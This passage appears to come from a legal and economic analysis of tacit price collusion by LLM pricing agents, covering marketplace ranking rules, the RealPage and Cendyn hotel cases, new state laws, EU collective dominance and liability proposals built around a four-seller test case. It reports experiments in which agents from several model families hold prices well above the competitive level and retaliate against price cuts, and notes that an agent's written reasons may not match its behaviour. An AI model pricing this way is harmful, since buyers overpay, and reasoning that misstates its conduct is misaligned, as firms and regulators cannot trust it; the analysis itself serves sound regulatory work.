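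Suppose a marketplace with Lee's four sellers shows buyers only the cheapest offer and chooses at random when there is a tie. The best collusive price is then 1.80. At that price the displayed seller earns 0.552 in a round, or 0.138 on average for each of the four. A seller that charges slightly less gets the display to itself and earns almost 0.552. If the others retaliate, competition drives the price down to cost and nobody earns anything. Cheating does not pay if

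δ ≥ (0.552 − 0.138) ÷ 0.552 = 0.75

The discount factor required for collusion rises from 0.56 to 0.75. This makes collusion harder, but firms that change prices every day have discount factors far above 0.75. Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market works in much the same way, and in one run four Gemini agents still held the highest price buyers would pay.

A stronger rule would let a seller that cuts its price keep the best position for a while, even if its rivals match the cut. The seller could then profit from the cut for longer and have less to fear from retaliation. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found in simulations that rules may need to take past prices into account in this way. Their simulations used self-learning programs, so LLM agents might respond differently.

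These rules have drawbacks for buyers. When products differ, a buyer who sees only the cheapest one may miss a better match. A seller that keeps its position after rivals have matched its price also faces less competition for a time. The marketplace also needs an incentive to lower prices. If it earns a percentage of each sale, lower prices may increase its sales but reduce its commission on each unit.

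## Who is liable when agents coordinate without a message

Ranking rules may lower prices, but they don't compensate buyers who have already overpaid. The law determines whether anyone owes those buyers money, and one test case shows how much the answer varies.

Suppose four firms sell in Lee's four-seller market. Each buys a pricing agent from a different vendor, tells it to maximise long-run profit and lets it read a public price list. The agents never exchange a message. After some weeks, prices settle at 1.95 for firm A and 1.80 for firms B, C and D, which is 35 to 47 percent above the competitive price of 1.33. About 11 percent of potential buyers buy nothing, compared with 2 percent at competitive prices.

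This outcome is possible but not the most likely. Lee's markets with all four models averaged 1.41, although those with only Gemini and Claude averaged 2.08.

### The test case under American federal law

Buyers who sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove an agreement. The four firms chose their vendors separately and reacted only to posted prices, so a court would probably call their pricing lawful interdependence. The agents' logs might help the firms, because a note such as "match any rival that drops below 1.80" shows that an agent expected its rivals to respond, but not that anyone promised anything.

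The FTC could try section 5 of the FTC Act, which doesn't require an agreement. In 1984, however, an appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of petrol additives that had announced price rises early and promised customers the best price given to anyone. The court held that without an agreement, the FTC must show at least an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The four firms have an obvious reason to use software, which costs less than staff and reacts faster. The FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie also relies on section 5, so the trial due in March 2027 may clarify how far the section reaches. Even if the FTC won against the four firms, it would usually get an order to stop rather than money for buyers.

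### Shared software that pools private data

American courts have been more receptive to antitrust claims when competitors give private data to the same software company. The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations that RealPage used landlords' non-public data, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to their competitors. The department also alleged that "guardrails" in the software overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised.

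RealPage and the department agreed on a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- **Data used to recommend a rent.** The software may use a landlord's own data and public data, but with narrow exceptions it may not use competitors' non-public data.
- **Data used to train the models.** Non-public data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in effect.
- **Design.** Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set it individually.
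- **Supervision.** A monitor checks compliance for three years.

RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in this settlement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *New limits for a rent algorithm*. But the landlord Greystar, which manages over 820,000 homes, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports. LivCor, another landlord, also reached a $7 million settlement with nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In May 2026, the government was still defending the RealPage settlement against critics (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) in the same case refers to the judgment as already entered.

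The four agents in the test case would satisfy the settlement's data rules without changing anything, because they see only public prices. According to the July filing, information also doesn't become non-public merely because a third party sells it by subscription. Under that definition, firms could buy a fast feed of each other's prices that hardly any customer would look at.

### Two groups of casino hotels

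Two appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests complained about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, and argued instead that the separate software licences had together raised prices.

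The court rejected this argument because a licence obliged a hotel to pay for advice but not to follow it. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests in Las Vegas want. The hotels all learn the same thing, but each still wants to win the others' customers.

Guests in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) made a stronger allegation against Atlantic City hotels. They said the hotels continuously sent Cendyn non-public prices and occupancy figures, which the software combined to recommend a price to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more.

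A trial court had dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it on July 29, 2026. The judges thought that a casino hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its prices, since guests also gamble. They reasoned that keeping prices high made sense only if each hotel trusted the others to do the same. The ruling lets the guests try to prove their allegations and does not find that the hotels colluded.

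A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes the two rulings as a split. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive only if competitors pooled private data. Holland & Knight's reading fits the opinions better. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the kind of claim that the Third Circuit revived.

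The Third and Ninth Circuits disagree about what a high acceptance rate means. Both complaints cited 90 percent. The Third Circuit thought this supported the claim of an agreement, while the Ninth thought a hotel might simply trust the advice or find it convenient.

| Case | Same software | Pooled private data | Other alleged contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage | Yes | Alleged | Meetings about pricing | Settlement |
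| Atlantic City hotels | Yes | Alleged | Industry events, advice to avoid price wars | Case continues |
| Las Vegas hotels | Yes | Not alleged | Claim of an agreement dropped | Case dismissed |
| Test case | No | No | None | Buyers would probably lose |

The International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formula. The court replied that the hotels had allegedly done more, because a shared system turned their private data into prices that each hotel expected the others to charge. The firms in the test case do less than the petrol stations, since they don't share a formula.

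The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that *Gibson* exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny even though such software can raise prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. Firms come close to doing this when they let a vendor's agent set prices automatically. Buyers in the test case would still have to explain how four separate contracts with four vendors harmed competition.

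### New laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing others into adopting its prices. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence a price. Each of the four agents might qualify, since its vendor presumably has other customers. But the firms neither conspired nor coerced anyone, so the ban wouldn't apply.

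The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Buyers only have to allege a plausible conspiracy, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This could give them access to the agents' logs, but they would still need to prove an agreement at trial. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* welcomes the law as a first step but argues that it doesn't go far enough.

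New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rental housing but comes closer to the test case. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. The law does not require the data to be private.

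If the four firms were New York landlords, a tenant could argue that each agent collects rivals' rents from the list and turns them into a recommendation. The landlords would answer that software reading a public list doesn't collect anything "from" their competitors. If the tenant is right, each landlord could be liable without having agreed to anything. The tenant's interpretation could also discourage a small landlord from using a program that checks local advertisements before suggesting a rent, even if the program leads the landlord to charge less.

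### Collective dominance in the European Union

The four firms have had no contact, so their pricing would probably not count as a concerted practice under Article 101. Article 102 does not require contact. It bans companies from abusing a dominant position, which several companies can hold together.

The European Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses on September 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). In the text of the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) confirms that tacit coordination can create collective dominance and sets out four factors to consider:

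1. **Common terms.** The companies can easily arrive at a shared idea of how to coordinate. Following a market leader can be enough, and algorithms from platforms or other third parties can help companies that differ from each other.
2. **Monitoring.** Each company can see whether the others are keeping to those terms. AI can make this possible in markets that would otherwise be less transparent.
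3. **Deterrence.** A company that cuts its price can expect the others to respond. The Commission doesn't need to prove an actual threat or punishment, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough.
4. **Stability.** Other competitors and customers can't upset the arrangement.

The test case fits the first two factors well and might fit the fourth. The third is less certain, because agents may keep prices high out of habit and, like Lee's Claude sellers, rarely respond when a rival undercuts them. The Commission would need evidence, perhaps from a simulated price cut, that a firm undercutting its rivals would lose its advantage.

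According to a footnote in the guidelines, algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. But dominance is lawful in itself, so the Commission would also have to show abuse. The guidelines describe abuse that excludes competitors, such as targeted price cuts against a newcomer, and nobody in the test case has done that.

The remaining option is to treat the high price itself as an abuse. The guidelines don't cover excessive prices, though their test for dominance also applies in such cases. Under a 1978 judgment about bananas, an authority asks whether the margin over cost is excessive and whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. Comparing the price with competing products would be useless here because they are all overpriced. If the Commission succeeded, it could fine the firms, but it acknowledges that authorities have rarely used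 Article 102 against tacit coordination. Wider use could also worry companies in concentrated markets whose prices are high for innocent reasons, such as recovering research costs.

### Proposals that would reach the test case

Existing law therefore leaves the buyers with little chance of compensation in most markets. Five proposals would change this in different ways.

| Proposal | What the buyers or an authority must prove | Who pays | Lawful conduct at risk |
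|---|---|---|---|
| Ban pricing that rewards and punishes rivals | An agent keeps prices high by responding to rivals in this way | Each firm with such an agent | Matching a rival's price cut |
| Count tacit collusion as an agreement | Prices are high because each firm expects the others to respond | All the firms involved | Ordinary pricing in markets with few sellers |
| Require firms to test and supervise agents | A firm skipped the checks or ignored the results | The careless firm | Automation by small sellers |
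| Make vendors liable | The agent tends to collude as sold | The vendor | Selling general-purpose models for pricing |
| Make sellers liable for outcomes | Prices are well above the competitive level | Every seller charging such prices | High prices with innocent causes |

### Banning rewards and punishments

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding rivals for keeping prices high and punishing them for cutting prices. An authority would not have to prove that the firms communicated. It could read the algorithm or test it with invented market data to see how it responds. Testing is more reliable for a language model, because the model's written reasons may not match its behaviour.

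Competitive firms also respond to price cuts. A shop that lowers its price because a rival has done so is usually helping buyers, and a ban that deterred such cuts would raise prices.

The size and length of the response can distinguish the two cases. Suppose firm D ignores future retaliation and picks the price that earns the most this round. Against the prices in the test case, it would charge 1.51. If firm B then cut its price from 1.80 to 1.50, D's best price would fall to 1.44, and it would return to 1.51 as soon as B went back up. An agent that instead dropped to 1.33 and stayed there for ten rounds would be giving up profit to punish B. An authority could ban that punishment and still allow the temporary cut to 1.44.

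This also offers firms a way to comply. They may use rivals' current prices, but they may not raise their own prices in the hope that rivals will follow, or keep their own prices high for fear of a price war. If all four firms in the test case did this, prices would go to about 1.51, then 1.38, 1.34 and 1.33. Each firm would choose its most profitable price at every step, so none would have to price irrationally in the short run. They would give up the long-run profit from coordination, as firms already do when they obey the ban on cartels.

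In practice, firms don't know the demand formula and would have to estimate it from small price experiments. They would also need to check that the agent understood the instruction, since GPT-5 mini agents priced far below the competitive level when told to ignore future profit.

The proposal would miss agents that start with high prices and rarely respond to their rivals. If firm A's agent keeps charging 1.95 regardless of what its rivals charge, it neither rewards nor punishes them, yet they can charge 1.80 partly because A's price is so high.

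### Counting tacit collusion as an agreement

Posner's early theory would cover more of these cases by treating a high price that rivals follow as an offer they have accepted. Louis Kaplow argues in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that the present law has its priorities backwards. Firms need to communicate most where high prices are hard to maintain, so a law aimed at communication misses some of the most harmful markets, where coordination is easy enough that firms don't need to talk.

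Turner objected that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals. Kaplow answers that the court can impose a fine instead, which gives firms a reason to avoid coordinated prices without telling them what to charge. The short-run rule for firm D also weakens Turner's objection, because under it a firm may consider its rivals' prices and must disregard only the rivals' later reactions.

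A more serious problem is that a firm may not know whether it is breaking the law. Firm C might charge 1.80 because its agent settled on that price, without any manager knowing the competitive price. American antitrust law lets buyers claim three times their losses and allows prison sentences for price fixing, which is harsh for a firm in C's position. Legislators could reduce this risk by allowing only civil fines and protecting firms that follow the short-run rule.

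They would also have to decide whether to include human sellers. *Collusion Risks* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to achieve and sustain, and that this reason doesn't hold for AI agents that do it easily. This justifies some extra caution about agents, but petrol companies in Perth tacitly colluded without language models. A rule for software alone could also encourage a firm to avoid it by having an employee approve every price the agent suggests. A rule for all sellers would apply to the island petrol stations that won their case in 2011.

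### Duties on firms and vendors

A duty to test and supervise its pricing agents would make a firm liable for carelessness rather than for charging a high price. *Collusion Risks* goes further, proposing a presumption that a firm using a reasoning agent intends to collude unless the firm shows that the agent competes. A milder version would require firms to test the agent against varied rivals, keep its logs and investigate warning signs.

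A firm can't test its agent against every agent its rivals might use, so the firm could pass an honest test and still end up in the test case. The duty therefore has to cover real prices too. Firm B could try 1.51 for one round and would earn 0.263 instead of 0.200. If its agent then went back to 1.80, B would have to find out why. The agent might predict retaliation or might have missed the gain, and B could correct it in either case. A business whose customers dislike frequent price changes might have a good reason to keep the higher price.

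These checks would be expensive for a seller with a few products on a marketplace. A vendor could test an agent once for thousands of customers, which is the best argument for vendor liability. The RealPage settlement already imposes design and data-handling duties on a vendor, although the agents in the test case comply with the data rules.

Vendors can reply that they don't control the market, the rivals or the customer's instructions. The wording of those instructions can change an agent's prices considerably, and the maker of a general chatbot may not even know that a customer uses it for pricing. Legislators could meet this objection by covering only products sold for pricing, and by making the vendor liable for the agent as supplied and the customer liable for any changes. Even so, each vendor in the test case could blame the other three. Some vendors might stop letting agents see rivals'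 prices, which would also prevent useful price matching.

### Liability for the price itself

The simplest rule would make firms pay whenever prices are well above the competitive level, whatever the cause. It would cover agents that punish price cuts, agents that habitually price high and agents whose reasoning nobody can interpret. It would also give firms a strong incentive to supervise their agents, even without a list of required checks.

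*Collusion Risks* rejects this as a sufficient solution because prices can be high for reasons unrelated to collusion. An authority that can't identify the cause will either do too little or punish lawful firms. Small errors in measuring costs have large effects. Suppose the four firms all charge the true competitive price of 1.33, but an authority believes each unit costs 0.90 instead of 1.00. It would put the competitive price at about 1.23 and conclude that each firm had overcharged buyers by 0.024 per round, or about 30 percent of its actual profit. Tripling the damages would take nearly all of that profit.

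Under a narrower rule, an authority could act only on large, lasting gaps between actual and competitive prices, and could require changes to the agents instead of payments for past overcharges. A firm wrongly found liable would lose less, since it would have a chance, before losing money, to show that its prices were competitive. But buyers who had already overpaid would get nothing, and a firm could keep the profit it made before the authority intervened.

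### When one firm leads and the others profit

These rules must also divide liability between firms. As in Lee's experiment, the seller that keeps prices high in the test case earns less than the sellers that follow it at slightly lower prices. The table gives the amounts per round.

| | Firm A | Firms B, C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Profit | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Extra profit compared with competition | 0.049 | 0.119 |
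| Amount its own customers overpay | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Extra profit available from its best one-round price cut | 0.115 | 0.063 |

Firm A charges the most but receives only 12 percent of the extra profit. It looks the most suspicious in a regret audit because it passes up the largest gain. Firms B, C and D look more competitive because they undercut A, yet they benefit more from the high prices.

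Asking who caused the harm doesn't settle liability either. If any one of the four firms alone charged 1.33, none of the others would earn more than about 0.084, close to the competitive profit of 0.0815. Each firm's high price is therefore necessary for the others' gains. Firm A may not have raised its price at all, since agents can arrive at high prices by starting high and cutting less than their rivals do.

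This division would be especially important under American law if the firms were treated as conspirators. Each conspirator is liable for the whole loss, and since a 1981 Supreme Court decision, federal antitrust law hasn't let one that pays make the others contribute. The customers of all four firms overpay by 0.437 per round, and tripling the damages, as that law requires, brings the total to 1.31. If they collected it all from A, A would pay ten times its profit for the round while the firms that gained most paid nothing. EU law also lets victims of a cartel claim the full loss from one member, but that member can recover a share from the others according to their responsibility. A court would then have to decide whether a firm's responsibility depends on leading, following or profiting.

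Charging each firm for what its own customers overpaid would be simpler and arguably fairer. Firm A would owe 0.085 and each of the others 0.117, before any tripling of damages. This would still leave out people who bought nothing because prices were too high.

The fairest division of liability might not be the cheapest way to prevent collusion. The leader, A, gains only 0.049 from the arrangement, so an expected penalty just above that would make it leave, whereas each follower would need a penalty of about 0.119. Penalising the leader more heavily could therefore bring prices down at a lower total cost. It would also give firms a reason to choose agents that wait for another to lead, and if every firm did so, prices might stay near the competitive level.
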